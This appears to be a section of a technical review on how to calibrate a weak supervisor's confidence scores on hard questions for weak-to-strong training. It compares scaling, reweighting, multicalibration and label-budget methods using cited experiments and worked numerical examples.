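In the experiment by Xu and colleagues, token probabilities responded better to difficulty than stated confidence did. Under the same assumption of overconfidence throughout, the average token probability in physics fell from about 79% at high school level to 64% at expert level, while accuracy fell from 61% to 38%. Token probabilities therefore fell about two thirds as much as accuracy, compared with about a quarter as much for stated confidence. They were still too high on the expert questions, but by less than stated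 confidence was.

Michael and colleagues got a different result for GPT-4o and two Llama models. Token probabilities tended to be higher than stated confidence, and their calibration was similar or slightly worse. This is probably because the models reasoned in writing before they answered. Once the reasoning ends with "the answer should be C", the model is almost certain to write C next, even if the reasoning was wrong. Xu and colleagues had used the probability of the first token, before any reasoning. The same problem may explain why Llama-3.1-8B's average confidence stayed near 0.97 on GSMHard, since models normally write out their working on such problems before giving the final answer.

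A supervisor that answers immediately, like the fine-tuned classifiers in the standard weak-to-strong experiment, avoids this problem, but none of these studies measured such a classifier at different levels of difficulty. The closest available evidence is the first-token results, which come from a general chat model.

Measuring uncertainty over the whole solution instead of the final answer doesn't solve the problem. *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?* (Bao, Cui and colleagues, 2026) tested several such measures on 500 problems from each of two competition mathematics collections, HARP and E2H-AMC. It used eight models and defined a problem's difficulty for each model as the share of the other seven that got it wrong. The table gives average rank correlations with difficulty, first for all problems and then for those the model answered correctly.

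| Measure | E2H-AMC, all | HARP, all | E2H-AMC, correct only | HARP, correct only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement among answers to seven rewordings | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.42 |
| Variety of answers in repeated attempts | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Length of the solution | 0.49 | 0.57 | 0.59 | 0.48 |
| Average uncertainty about the next token | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.13 | 0.15 |

A measure can correlate with difficulty simply because it detects the model's own mistakes, and the columns for correct answers rule out this explanation. Among correct answers, token-level uncertainty has almost no relation to difficulty, so an easy problem and a hard one can get the same score. The other measures still reflect difficulty, so they could serve as additional inputs for a calibration map. Solution length can be measured from a single answer, while the first two measures require the supervisor to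 answer each question several times. Bao and colleagues had those two for only four of the eight models, so the order of the top three rows is uncertain.

On the hardest questions, token-level uncertainty can fall again. *Between Underthinking and Overthinking* (2025) reports this for a reasoning model on GSM8K. The model's uncertainty was highest on questions it got right about a fifth of the time, and lower on those it got right less often. However, the study grouped questions by the model's accuracy, which partly produces this result. A question that a model answers with the same mistake every time will be in the lowest group, and the model will tend to be sure of that mistake. The models' solutions also did not get consistently longer on the hardest questions, so length may stop indicating difficulty on the questions where a team most needs that information.

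### Recall and reasoning

Many trusted examples will be questions that someone can answer by looking up a fact, while the hard questions in the pool may need long reasoning. *Beyond Confidence*, by Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026), shows that this difference affects how well models can assess their answers. They gave 12 models 38 tasks, split into a Standard group from an established collection and a Hard group from more demanding benchmarks. After each answer, the model rated its confidence from 1 to 10, along with six other things, including the effort the task took and its own ability to do the task.

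The gap between confidence and accuracy shrank as models got larger on Standard tasks, but even large models remained badly calibrated on Hard tasks. A more capable weak supervisor may therefore look well calibrated on ordinary questions but still be badly calibrated on difficult ones. The two groups contain different tasks, so difficulty may not be the only cause of the difference in calibration.

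Effort ratings, reversed so that low effort predicts success, were less over-optimistic than confidence. This comparison is shaky because an effort rating of 7 is not a probability and has to be converted into one. Effort was also usually better at separating correct answers from wrong ones, which is more convincing evidence because it does not depend on the conversion. On Hard tasks, the best rating for each model ranked a correct answer above a wrong one more often than confidence did, by 7 to 9 percentage points on average. This slightly overstates the advantage, because the best of the seven ratings was picked afterwards. Effort worked best on reasoning tasks, while confidence and ability were more useful on tasks that mainly required recall.

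In *Confidence is Not Universal* (ICML 2026), researchers trained models to state calibrated confidence on some tasks and tested them on others. Training on reasoning tasks carried over to other reasoning tasks, and training on finding or copying information carried over to similar tasks. But training on finding and copying did not carry over to reasoning, and training across the two families made both calibration and accuracy worse. The researchers restored the transfer by separating uncertainty about the reasoning from uncertainty about where the evidence is.

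That experiment suggests that a confidence of 0.8 can correspond to different levels of accuracy on factual questions and reasoning problems, though it changed the models and so did not directly test a calibration map. A team that calibrates on easy factual questions and applies the map to hard reasoning problems may therefore add an error from the change in question type to the error from difficulty. Using easy reasoning problems as the trusted examples would avoid the added error.

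Bhattacharyya and colleagues found that, even among reasoning tasks, a model's ratings predicted its failures less well on harder tasks. If this is also true of a supervisor's confidence, the best Platt curve for hard problems has a flatter slope as well as a lower intercept, so lowering only the intercept would leave the highest scores too high. In the fits by Ma and colleagues, however, the slope was higher on GSMHard than on GSM8K for four of their five models. But GSMHard differs from GSM8K mostly in the size of the numbers, and problems that need longer or less familiar reasoning may behave differently.

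## Checking and repairing confidence on hard examples

Before anyone labels the hard questions, a team can run the weak supervisor on them, apply the calibration map and compute the average corrected confidence. It can also check whether the raw scores fall below the range that the trusted examples cover. But it cannot tell how many of the weak labels are correct, so it cannot measure the calibration error.

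If the team does know the accuracy, it can use the lower bound that Afrin and Shihab proved:

$$\text{calibration error} \ge |\text{accuracy} - \text{average confidence}|.$$

The left-hand side is what the ECE estimates. The right-hand side can be smaller because gaps with opposite signs cancel. If the map is right on average for easy inputs, it follows that

$$\text{error on hard inputs} \ge |\text{change in accuracy}| - |\text{change in average confidence}|,$$

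where both changes are from easy inputs to hard ones. When accuracy drops from 95% to 65% and average corrected confidence only from 0.95 to 0.85, the error on the hard inputs is at least 20 points.

The inequality can show that a map is bad but not that it is good. In the earlier example with reversed scores, accuracy and average confidence match, but every confidence is wrong by 50 points. If the scores had kept their usual meaning, both averages would be the same and the error would be zero. Without hard labels, the team also doesn't know the accuracy. Afrin and Shihab's other example showed that no method using only easy labels and unlabeled hard inputs can guarantee calibration on the hard ones. Every repair therefore needs either some hard labels or an assumption about hard inputs that the team cannot check.

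### An audit of language-model judges

Afrin and Shihab's experiment with language-model judges also shows how much a few labels from the new task help. Each judge read a question, a reference answer and a small model's answer, then gave a probability that the small model was correct. The 13 judges ranged from models with about a billion parameters to Claude Sonnet 4.5. They scored answers on eight kinds of task, and eight of the judges also scored a second model's answers, for a total of 1,176 transfers from one task to another.

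As before, a transfer is harmful if it gives a worse Brier score than no correction. The main results cover the eight smallest judges, with 448 transfers for each model's answers.

| Map | Labels used for the fit | Change in Brier score | Harmful transfers | Harmful, second model's answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Platt scaling | 24 from one other task | −0.052 | 34% | 24% |
| Isotonic regression | 24 from one other task | −0.078 | 33% | 22% |
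| Temperature scaling | 24 from one other task | −0.147 | 13% | 8% |
| Temperature scaling | 168 from all seven other tasks | −0.163 | 17% | 9% |
| Platt scaling | 16 from the new task | −0.136 | 12% | 11% |
| Temperature scaling | 16 from the new task | −0.171 | 9% | 5% |

The drop in harm rate from 34% to 9% that Afrin and Shihab emphasize combines two changes, from Platt scaling to temperature scaling and from another task's labels to the new task's. Changing only the scaling method lowers the rate to 13%. Using labels from the new task helps Platt scaling (34% to 12%) much more than temperature scaling (13% to 9%), presumably because Platt scaling's intercept is fitted to the old task's accuracy.

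The test was also easy to pass because the judges' raw Brier scores averaged 0.414, worse than the 0.25 they would get by answering 0.5 every time. Temperature scaling on 16 new labels brought the average to 0.243, so much of its benefit may come from pulling extreme confidence scores towards 0.5. Claude Sonnet 4.5 started at a better 0.232. Platt scaling from another task worsened this by 0.052 on average, while Platt scaling on 16 new labels improved it by the same amount.

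The harm rates are imprecise. Each test set had only 24 answers, so chance alone can make a map look slightly harmful. Also, a map fitted on the new task doesn't depend on the old task, so the 9% rate comes from 64 different cases, six of them harmful. The 95% confidence interval for that rate runs from 0% to 24%, and the interval for transferred Platt scaling runs from 18% to 48%.

The shift in this audit was between kinds of task rather than levels of difficulty, and the judges had a reference answer, which a weak supervisor lacks. We therefore can't infer from it how often a calibration map fitted on easy examples does harm on hard ones. The results do suggest that a few labels from the target inputs are more useful than many from other inputs.

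Ma and colleagues likewise recommend calibration examples that match both the model and the difficulty level. When they fitted isotonic regression to Qwen3-4B's answers on GSM8K and applied it to Llama-3.1-8B's answers on the same dataset, Llama's ECE rose from 0.166 to 0.624. A team that replaces its weak supervisor should fit a new calibration map, even if the questions stay the same.

### Reweighting the trusted examples

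Importance weighting gives more influence to the trusted examples that resemble the pool. Each trusted input x gets the weight

$$w(x) = \frac{p_{\text{pool}}(x)}{p_{\text{trusted}}(x)},$$

and an optimizer then fits the map by minimizing the weighted log loss. This works because

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{pool}}[\text{loss}] = \mathbb{E}_{\text{trusted}}[w(x)\cdot\text{loss}],$$

provided that two conditions hold. A given input must have the same chance of a correct weak label in both sets, which is usually reasonable unless somebody filtered the trusted set by outcome. And every kind of input in the pool must also occur among the trusted examples.

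Nobody knows the two densities, so researchers usually estimate their ratio. *Transferable Calibration with Lower Bias and Variance in Domain Adaptation* (2020) does this with a classifier that learns to distinguish the two sets. If the classifier gives an input probability c of coming from the pool, and a share ρ of its training inputs came from there, then

$$w(x) = \frac{1-\rho}{\rho}\cdot\frac{c(x)}{1-c(x)}.$$

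Suppose that half of the pool is hard, but only 10 of 200 trusted examples are. Each hard example gets a weight of 0.5/0.05 = 10 and each easy one a weight of 0.5/0.95, or about 0.53. The ten hard labels now have as much influence as the other 190, and the effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², drops from 200 to 38. The method is useless if none of the trusted examples are hard, because there are no hard labels to give more weight to.

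*Calibrated Prediction with Covariate Shift via Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2020) assumes that the weights are bounded, which rules this case out. To make the assumption more plausible, its method learns features in which the two sets look alike. When the sets differ in difficulty, those features could hide whether a question is hard. All the weights would then be close to 1, and the map would barely change.

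Even perfect weights produce only one map for the whole pool. At the same raw confidence, the supervisor in the earlier example is right on 95% of easy inputs and 65% of hard ones. If half the pool is hard, the weighted map gives 0.80 to both, which is correct on average but 15 points too high for the hard inputs.

Afrin and Shihab checked their weighting on simulated data where the two sets overlapped. It lowered the average Brier score from 0.324 to 0.256, about as much as the true weights did. On the real transfers, the score was 0.362 both with and without weights. The classifier could separate the two tasks almost perfectly from the text of the questions, so there was hardly any overlap to use. After Afrin and Shihab capped the largest weights, the rest were nearly equal and the effective sample size was 23.9 out of 24. A high value is normally reassuring, but this one was high because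 the weights were too similar to change the score.

Importance weighting can also make calibration much worse. Salvador, Voleti and colleagues (2021), in *Frustratingly Easy Uncertainty Estimation for Distribution Shift*, tested two weighted versions of temperature scaling on the ImageNet sketches. The ECE was 38.8% with one and 52.2% with the other, compared with 22.3% for raw confidence and 16.1% for ordinary temperature scaling. But one of the weighted versions had the lowest average ECE of the six methods tested on Office-Home, a set of images of everyday objects in four visual styles. Its average ECE there was 11.3%, compared with 14.0% for raw confidence. The networks in that test had also trained on unlabeled images in the new style.

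A more varied trusted set makes extreme weights less likely. *Confidence Calibration for Domain Generalization under Covariate Shift* (2021) fits one temperature on several kinds of data for this reason. But adding easy questions from more subjects doesn't add any hard ones. *Unsupervised Calibration under Covariate Shift* (2020) proposes weighted versions of Platt and temperature scaling, and treats a calibration map fitted on labels from the new data as the gold standard.

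### Separate maps for easy and hard inputs

A team with labels on both easy and hard inputs can fit a separate map to each group. This removes the error caused by difficulty, as long as the team can tell which map to use for each input in the pool. The difficulty measure that Bao and colleagues used requires the right answers, so it works for trusted examples but not for the pool, where the team needs a visible sign of difficulty, such as school level or the length of the supervisor's solution.

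Such signs are imperfect. Suppose that half of the inputs are hard, the sign is right 80% of the time, and accuracy is again 95% on easy inputs and 65% on hard ones. Accuracy is then 71% on the inputs marked as hard and 89% on those marked as easy. Calibrating each marked group separately gives hard inputs an average confidence of about 0.75, which is 10 points too high. The error would be 15 points with a single map fitted on both groups, and 30 points with a map fitted only on easy inputs.

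Multicalibration extends the idea to many groups, which may overlap. It requires that, for every group g and every confidence p,

$$\mathbb{E}[\,c - q \mid q = p,\ x \in g\,] = 0,$$

where q is the corrected confidence and c is 1 for a correct label and 0 for a wrong one. Detommaso, Bertran and colleagues (2024), in *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs*, form groups by clustering similar questions or by asking a language model about each question. It might say, for instance, whether a question requires at least high-school knowledge. The basic algorithm then works as follows.

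1. Round all confidences to a grid, such as 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on.
2. For each combination of group and confidence, compute the average of c − q.
3. Find the combination where the square of this average, multiplied by the share of examples it covers, is largest.
4. Add the average to the confidences there, and repeat until no combination exceeds a chosen tolerance.

Many combinations contain few examples, so the algorithm overfits. On MMLU its average Brier score was 0.252, worse than the 0.228 from a single Platt map. Detommaso and colleagues lowered it to 0.225 by adjusting larger ranges of confidence at once and stopping when the score on separate validation data stopped improving. Raw confidence scored 0.305, so a single Platt map gave most of the improvement. The pattern was similar within subjects. In mathematics, the typical gap between confidence and accuracy fell from about 40 points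 to 15 with the improved algorithm and 16 with one Platt map. (These are square roots of the average squared errors they report.) The improved algorithm's advantage over a Platt map might be larger for groups based on difficulty, which they did not test separately.

The guarantee is weak for rare groups. It limits a group's average squared error to the tolerance α divided by the group's share of the examples. With α = 0.001, the typical gap is below 4.5 points for a group with half of the examples, but it can reach 22 points for a group with 2%. A group with no examples gets no guarantee. Detommaso and colleagues also warn that their guarantees cover only questions distributed like the calibration set.

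Groups can also depend on how the model reached its answer. *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (2026) includes the model's written reasoning in the input. That would allow groups based on solution length, which was one of the better signs of difficulty in Bao and colleagues' experiments.

Even a team that uses a single map should report its errors by group. If 90% of the examples are easy with an error of 2 points and 10% are hard with an error of 30, the pooled error is only 4.8 points. *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026) avoids this problem by giving each subject area equal weight. Weighting the two groups equally here would give an error of 16 points. *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* (2026) also reports the ECE of the worst group, which would be 30 points here.

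### A temperature for each input

A small network can predict a separate temperature for each input, so inputs don't have to be sorted into groups. *Sample-dependent Adaptive Temperature Scaling for Improved Calibration* (2022) does this for image classifiers, using information from the trained classifier. *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling* (2024) predicts a temperature for each token from the language model's last hidden state, the list of numbers the model uses to compute the next token.

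In the image version, training lowers the temperature on inputs that the classifier gets right and raises it on those it gets wrong. The network therefore has to learn to recognize inputs that the classifier is likely to get wrong. The classifier makes few mistakes on easy trusted examples, so the network may mostly learn to output low temperatures, and hard inputs may produce kinds of mistakes that it has never seen. The same shortage of wrong labels already affects fitting a single temperature, and the network has many more parameters to fit.

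The trust function of Uzunoğlu and colleagues, which also uses internal activations, gives some reason for optimism. However, its expected calibration error (ECE) on harder mathematics is 0.11, which would still matter if the scores were used as probabilities.

A better raw score can also help. For Llama-3.1-8B on GSMHard, Ma and colleagues found that averaging token probabilities over the whole solution, instead of only the final answer, lowered the ECE from 0.622 to 0.457. A geometric mean, which is more sensitive to unlikely tokens, lowered it to 0.320. Neither change requires labels or extra runs of the model. A third score, which measures how much the answer's probabilities change when random parts of the network are switched off, lowered the ECE to 0.152. But Ma and colleagues tuned that method separately for each model and dataset, so it may not work as well on hard questions without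 labels.

Developers can also train the supervisor to state its confidence more accurately. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) adds a fine-tuning stage before reinforcement learning for calibrated confidence. On MinervaMath, one of its harder mathematics tests, the added stage reduced the expected calibration error (ECE) from 23% to 12%.

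### Making harder examples from easy ones

If nobody can label hard inputs, a team may be able to make easy ones harder without changing their labels. Salvador and colleagues pixelated 5,000 labeled photographs at five strengths and fitted a temperature to each version and to the originals. For a new collection without labels, they computed the classifier's average confidence and used the temperature from the version with the closest average. A hundred new images were enough to make this match. They also tried a simpler method that fits one temperature to all six versions together.

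The table gives the ECE in percent. VisDA-2017 tests networks trained on computer-generated images with photographs of real objects.

| Test images | No correction | Ordinary temperature | Closest version | All versions together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2, version A | 8.8 | 4.8 | 4.4 | 4.7 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 22.3 | 16.1 | 10.7 | 15.9 |
| Office-Home, average of 12 shifts | 14.0 | 13.9 | 14.3 | 12.5 |
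| VisDA-2017, average of 6 networks | 22.8 | 23.0 | 17.2 | 14.1 |

Choosing the closest version worked best on the sketches, where it did about as well as blending an easy map with a hard one did for a larger network. Like the blend, it assumes that average confidence shows how hard the images are. If the classifier stays confident on hard images, the method picks the undamaged photographs and changes nothing. This probably happened in four of the twelve Office-Home shifts, where the method's ECE was identical to that of ordinary temperature scaling. In one of them, from artworks to clip art, the ECE was 28%.

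For language models, arithmetic problems with larger numbers, as in GSMHard, could serve as the harder versions. Llama's confidence barely falls on them, so matching by average confidence would probably fail for the same reason as blending. Fitting one map to all the versions together avoids that problem. But a map that is right for large numbers may be wrong for a long proof, and the team would need labels on proofs to find out.

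### Searching for regions nobody defined

Sometimes a team has labels on a varied set of inputs but doesn't know which kinds cause trouble. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026), in *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes*, look for such regions automatically. Their method trains a network that places each input at a point in space, so that inputs with similar calibration errors end up close together. It then estimates the error at a new input x from its labeled neighbors:

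$$\hat\delta(x) = \frac{\sum_i K(x,x_i)\,(c_i-p_i)}{\sum_i K(x,x_i)},$$

where K is larger for closer points and p is the raw confidence. A negative value means that the supervisor is overconfident there. The network trains to make these local averages large in either direction, because averages near zero may hide opposite errors. A penalty stops it from isolating each example, which would make the estimates pure noise.

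Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tried this on 12 language models and four datasets. In 18 of the 48 combinations, the smoothed ECE was at least 6 points higher in the worst region than overall, and that region held 41% of the test examples on average. Temperature scaling and isotonic regression improved calibration overall but often worsened it on inputs where it had been good. The local correction reduced the error in both overconfident and underconfident regions without worsening calibration where it had been good.

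These regions may not correspond to difficulty, and the method can only find them where it has labels. If a hard input's labeled neighbors are all easy, the formula still returns an estimate based on them. The sum of the K values gives some warning, because it is small when all the labeled examples are far away. A team could use it to choose which inputs to label next. The warning can fail, though, because a network trained without hard examples may place hard inputs right next to easy ones.

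### Lowering confidence by a margin

A team can also subtract a margin from the confidence on inputs that look hard. Subtracting it from the log-odds keeps the result between 0 and 1. In the example with accuracies of 95% and 65%, the right margin is 2.3. If the accuracy on hard inputs were 80% instead, the same margin would leave the confidence 15 points too low.

Easy examples can't show how large the margin should be. The drop in the Platt intercepts from GSM8K to GSMHard, about 2 for most models, gives a rough sense of scale. A margin of 2 lowers a confidence of 0.95 to 0.72 and one of 0.80 to 0.35. The jump in difficulty between those two datasets was large, and other jumps could require a much smaller margin.

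Lower confidence isn't always safer. In one of Afrin and Shihab's tests, a judge's score was accepted if it was at least 0.5. A Platt map fitted on the other tasks pushed many scores below 0.5, so the accepted share fell from 74% to 37%. The average loss per decision, calculated by a rule fixed in advance, rose from 0.507 to 0.728. When a team filters weak labels by confidence, subtracting the same margin from every label's confidence has the same effect as raising the cut-off.

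In the extreme case, a team could assign a confidence of 0.5 to every label on a hard two-answer question. This avoids overconfidence, but a soft label of 0.5 gives no information about which answer is right. The labels would therefore provide no supervision on the questions for which people want weak-to-strong training.

### What hard labels cost

The number of labels needed to estimate an accuracy a to within m, with 95% confidence, is approximately

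$$n = \frac{1.96^2\,a(1-a)}{m^2}.$$

Estimating an accuracy near 65% to within 10 points, with 95% confidence, takes 3.84 × 0.2275 / 0.01, or about 88 labels. A margin of 5 points takes 350 labels and a margin of 3 points takes 972, while 16 labels give a margin of 23 points. If three experts each spend half an hour on a question (an invented figure), 88 questions take 132 hours of expert time and 350 take 525. The questions must be a random sample of the hard part of the pool, including those the experts would rather skip.

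Eighty-eight labels are enough to detect a serious problem. Suppose 57 of them are correct and the average corrected confidence on the hard inputs is 0.95. The accuracy then probably lies between 55% and 75%, so the calibration error is at least 20 points by Afrin and Shihab's inequality. Afrin and Shihab also developed a formal certificate of failure, but it needs at least 1,266 labels per task to bring its basic margin down to 5 points. In simulations with 1,024 labels, it detected only 13% of the maps with an error above 10 points. It needs more labels partly because it covers several maps at once and must also estimate accuracy and confidence on the easy data. A team that has fixed one map in advance can compare accuracy and confidence on the hard inputs directly.

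The same labels can help repair the map. Ma and colleagues found that 50 labels from the right dataset already improved calibration substantially. Their Platt fits also suggest a simpler option, which they did not test. The slope changed little from GSM8K to GSMHard for several models, so a team could keep the slope from its easy examples and refit only the intercept. With 88 hard labels, the intercept would have a margin of about 0.44 in log-odds, which matches the 10-point margin on the accuracy. Where overconfidence is harmful, the team could use the lower end of the intercept's range.

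Labels on hard examples also show whether confidence still separates correct labels from wrong ones. The usual measure is the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct label has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 is chance level. With 57 correct labels and 31 wrong ones, the AUROC of an uninformative confidence score would usually land between 0.37 and 0.63, so the team can learn much only from a value outside that range.

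*Confidence-Based Adaptive Retrieval Fails Where It Matters Most* (2026) found that this separation disappears on very hard medical questions. On MedQA, where its main model answered 72% of questions correctly, the AUROC was 0.78. On the harder MedXpertQA, DeepSeek-V4-Pro answered 41% correctly and its AUROC was 0.41, so its wrong answers tended to have higher confidence than its correct ones. The best of the five models, Qwen3.7-Plus, reached only 0.61.

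If a weak supervisor's confidence doesn't distinguish correct labels from incorrect ones on hard examples, rescaling cannot fix it, because rescaling doesn't reorder the labels. At best, rescaling can give every hard label the same confidence, equal to the average accuracy of those labels.

### When experts get hard labels wrong

Experts also make mistakes on hard questions, and these change the supervisor's apparent accuracy. Let a be its true accuracy on questions with two possible answers, and let e be the share of questions that the experts get wrong. Let s be the share of those expert errors on which the supervisor is wrong too. Then

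$$\text{apparent accuracy} = a + e\,(2s-1).$$

When the expert and the supervisor are both wrong on a two-answer question, they agree, so the supervisor's wrong label is counted as correct. When only the expert is wrong, the supervisor's correct label is counted as wrong. Suppose the supervisor's true accuracy is a = 0.65 and the expert's error rate is e = 0.20. If their mistakes are independent, the supervisor is also wrong on a share s = 0.35 of the expert's errors. Its apparent accuracy is then 59%, so the map would be 6 points too low. If the supervisor is wrong on every question the expert gets wrong, its apparent accuracy is 85%, and the map would be 20 points too high.

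Both errors are smaller than the 30-point error from perfect labels on easy questions, so in this example it is better to have labels on hard questions, even if 20% of them are wrong. But shared mistakes are a danger, because the same question may mislead both people and models.

If the mistakes are independent, the team can correct for them by inverting the formula:

$$a = 0.5 + \frac{\text{apparent accuracy} - 0.5}{1-2e}.$$

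The division also magnifies the sampling error. With e = 0.20, a margin of 10 points requires about 259 labels instead of 88. To estimate e, two experts can label the same questions separately. If each errs independently on 20% of the questions, they will agree on 68%. If they share mistakes, they will agree more often and seem more reliable than they are. The team should keep the questions on which the experts disagree, since dropping them would make the sample easier again. *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* adapts the group-wise method to imperfect labels by correcting the gaps between labels and confidence before looking for the largest one.

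Automatic labels have similar problems. Afrin and Shihab used a text-overlap rule to label the summaries in their audit and had a small language model decide the borderline cases. The rule alone reproduced only 32.5% of those labels, so they treat the summarization results as secondary.

### Choosing a repair by the labels available

The label counts in this table are rough guides based on the calculations and small studies above. Nobody has tested them as rules for weak-to-strong training.

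| Labels available | What to do | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Easy examples only | Use temperature scaling, but keep the raw confidence if T is below 1. Lower the confidence on inputs that look hard, or leave them out. | Overconfidence on hard inputs, of unknown size |
| Easy examples and harder versions with known answers | Fit one temperature to all versions together. | The artificial difficulty may differ from the real kind. |
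| Mostly easy examples with a few hard ones | Use importance weights to get the average over the pool right. | The result depends on the few hard labels and stays too high on hard inputs. |
| About 16 random hard examples | Fit one temperature for the hard inputs. | The accuracy is uncertain by more than 20 points. |
| About 90 random hard examples | Compare accuracy with average confidence, then refit the intercept for hard inputs. | Errors may remain at particular scores or on particular kinds of question. |
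| Several hundred examples at each level of difficulty | Fit separate maps or use multicalibration, and report the worst group. | Some pool inputs will end up in the wrong group. |
| Thousands of varied examples, with no known groups | Search for miscalibrated regions. | Regions without labels stay hidden. |
| Hard examples labeled by experts who sometimes err | Have two experts label each question, estimate their error rate and correct for it. | Mistakes that experts and supervisor share make the supervisor look too accurate. |
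| Hard examples on which confidence doesn't separate right from wrong | Give all hard labels the same confidence, equal to their accuracy. | The confidence cannot help to select labels. |

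## What the miscalibrated confidence does to the strong model

If the weak supervisor is still overconfident after these repairs, the harm to the strong model depends on how its trainers use the confidence. They can turn it into soft labels, use it to weight each label's loss, keep only the labels whose confidence is above a fixed cut-off, or rank the labels by confidence and keep the top n.

The earlier supervisor is right on 95% of easy inputs and 65% of hard ones. It labels a pool of 7,000 easy and 3,000 hard questions, each with two possible answers, and gives every label a raw confidence of 0.90. A map fitted on easy examples then raises each confidence to 0.95.

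### Soft labels and weights

Let q be the soft label, which here is the corrected confidence, and let p be the probability that the strong model gives to the supervisor's answer. The loss on one question is

$$-q\ln p-(1-q)\ln(1-p),$$

and its derivative with respect to the log-odds of p is p − q. Training therefore moves p towards q until the two are equal. On hard questions it moves p towards 0.95, when 0.65 would be right. The overconfidence also makes the push stronger. If the strong model starts out undecided (p = 0.5), the push is 0.45 instead of 0.15, so a label on a hard question has three times the influence it should have.

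Trainers can also use plain labels, which name one answer without a probability, and multiply each label's loss by a weight that depends on the confidence c. The table compares three formulas for this weight, and its last two columns give the share of the total weight that falls on wrong labels.

| Weight | At c = 0.95 | At c = 0.65 | Wrong labels' share if c is 0.95 everywhere | Wrong labels' share if c is 0.65 on hard questions |
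|---|---|---|---|---|
| c | 0.95 | 0.65 | 14% | 12% |
| 2c − 1 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 14% | 9% |
| ln(c/(1−c)) | 2.94 | 0.62 | 14% | 7% |

An undecided strong model responds to a soft label like a plain label with weight 2c − 1. The log-odds in the last row are the best weights for combining several independent labels on the same question. They benefit most from good calibration, so they lose most when the calibration map is fitted on easy examples. Weighting by c hardly distinguishes the two groups even when the confidence is perfectly calibrated.

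*Named Entity Recognition with Small Strongly Labeled and Large Weakly Labeled Data* smooths its confidence estimates to allow for undetected errors and to prevent overfitting. Smoothing can limit how much any single label counts, but it would not help in this example because it would change the weights of easy and hard questions by the same amount.

Image segmentation, in which a model assigns a class to every pixel, provides some evidence that poorly calibrated soft labels reduce accuracy. *DA-Cal* (2026) adapted segmentation models to a new kind of image using machine-made labels. Uncalibrated soft labels gave significantly worse segmentation than plain labels, and calibration left only a small gap. However, *DA-Cal* studied a shift between kinds of image and did not fit its calibration on easy examples only.

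### A fixed cut-off and the top n

Suppose the trainers accept every label with a confidence of at least 0.93. All 10,000 labels have a confidence of 0.95, so they all pass, and the trainers expect 500 of them to be wrong. But 1,400 are wrong, 350 on easy questions and 1,050, or three quarters, on hard ones. If the confidence had been accurate on hard questions too, only the 7,000 easy labels would have passed, and 350 of them would have been wrong.

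The stricter selection isn't necessarily better for the strong model, because it also discards 1,950 correct labels on hard questions. Burns and colleagues tried training on only the highest-confidence 5% to 20% of labels in each class. This helped when about 60% of the weak labels were correct but stopped helping at around 70% to 80%. In the example, 86% of all the labels are correct, which is above that range. But Burns and colleagues also discarded a much larger share of their labels than the cut-off here would.

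Keeping the top n labels depends only on their order, and a strictly increasing map never changes the order. For questions with two answers, this covers temperature scaling and Platt scaling with a positive slope. A map fitted on easy examples then selects exactly the same labels as a map fitted on hard ones, or as no map at all. (Isotonic regression can create ties, which the trainers have to break somehow. With more than two answers, temperature scaling can change the order slightly, because the confidence depends on the logits of all the answers.)

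So a single calibration map can't cause or fix the errors in a top-n selection. If a label scored 0.90 is less likely to be correct on a hard question than on an easy one, the ranking still treats the two labels as equally good, whichever map is used. Separate maps for easy and hard questions can fix this, and in the example they would rank the 7,000 easy labels first.

The trainers also have to choose n. If they add labels until the corrected confidence predicts 500 errors, they will keep all 10,000 and get 1,400 errors, just as with the cut-off.

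### Trust functions on harder mathematics

The best test of top-n selection on harder questions comes from Uzunoğlu and colleagues, whose trust function uses the supervisor's activations to judge its labels. They trained the function on one part of MATH, calibrated it on another, and applied it to Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad-level problems. They then used reinforcement learning to train the strong model on the top-ranked labels and tested it on AIME, an American mathematics competition.

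For comparison, they trained strong models on the same number of labels selected in other ways. The table gives accuracy in percent. "Raw confidence" here is the average log-probability of the supervisor's answer.

| Supervisor → strong model | Before training | Random labels | Raw confidence | Stated confidence | Trust function | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B → Qwen3-4B | 10.9 | 19.6 | 20.7 | 18.7 | 22.0 | 22.9 |
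| Qwen3-1.7B → Qwen3-8B | 18.9 | 26.0 | 25.6 | 25.9 | 26.6 | 27.4 |
| Qwen3-4B → Qwen3-8B | 18.9 | 27.2 | 26.7 | 27.1 | 27.9 | 28.7 |
| Qwen3-8B → Qwen3-8B | 18.9 | 26.8 | 27.3 | 26.5 | 27.4 | 28.4 |

With the trust function, the strong models got 89% to 92.5% of the improvement that true labels gave. They did so even though only 68% to 73% of the selected labels were correct and the trust scores had an ECE of 0.08 to 0.11 on Omni-MATH. The scores still ranked the labels fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.81 to 0.83.

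Selection by raw confidence did worse than random selection in two of the four settings, and selection by stated confidence did worse in all four. Most of these differences are half a point or less, and Uzunoğlu and colleagues did not test them for significance. For the random selection, they also used the true answers to measure the supervisor's accuracy at each level of difficulty, and based the number of problems drawn from each level on that accuracy. A team without labels on hard problems could not measure this, so the random selection had an unusual advantage.

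Random labels already gave 72% to 85% of the improvement, so the strong model can do well on this test even with poor labels. One reason may be that Qwen models can improve at mathematics under reinforcement learning even when the rewards have little to do with correct answers. To rule this out, Uzunoğlu and colleagues repeated the experiment with Gemma3-1B as the supervisor and Llama-3.1-8B as the strong model, since Llama is less prone to this effect. They trained the trust function on GSM8K, selected 500 labels from MATH, and tested on 500 other MATH problems.

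Llama's accuracy was 45.8% before training. Training on labels selected by raw confidence lowered it to 41.3%, which was worse than the 43.0% it reached with random labels. Training with the trust function raised it to 51.1%, and true labels raised it to 51.7%, so the trust function achieved about 90% of the possible improvement. The paper gives 92.2%, which does not match its accuracy figures.

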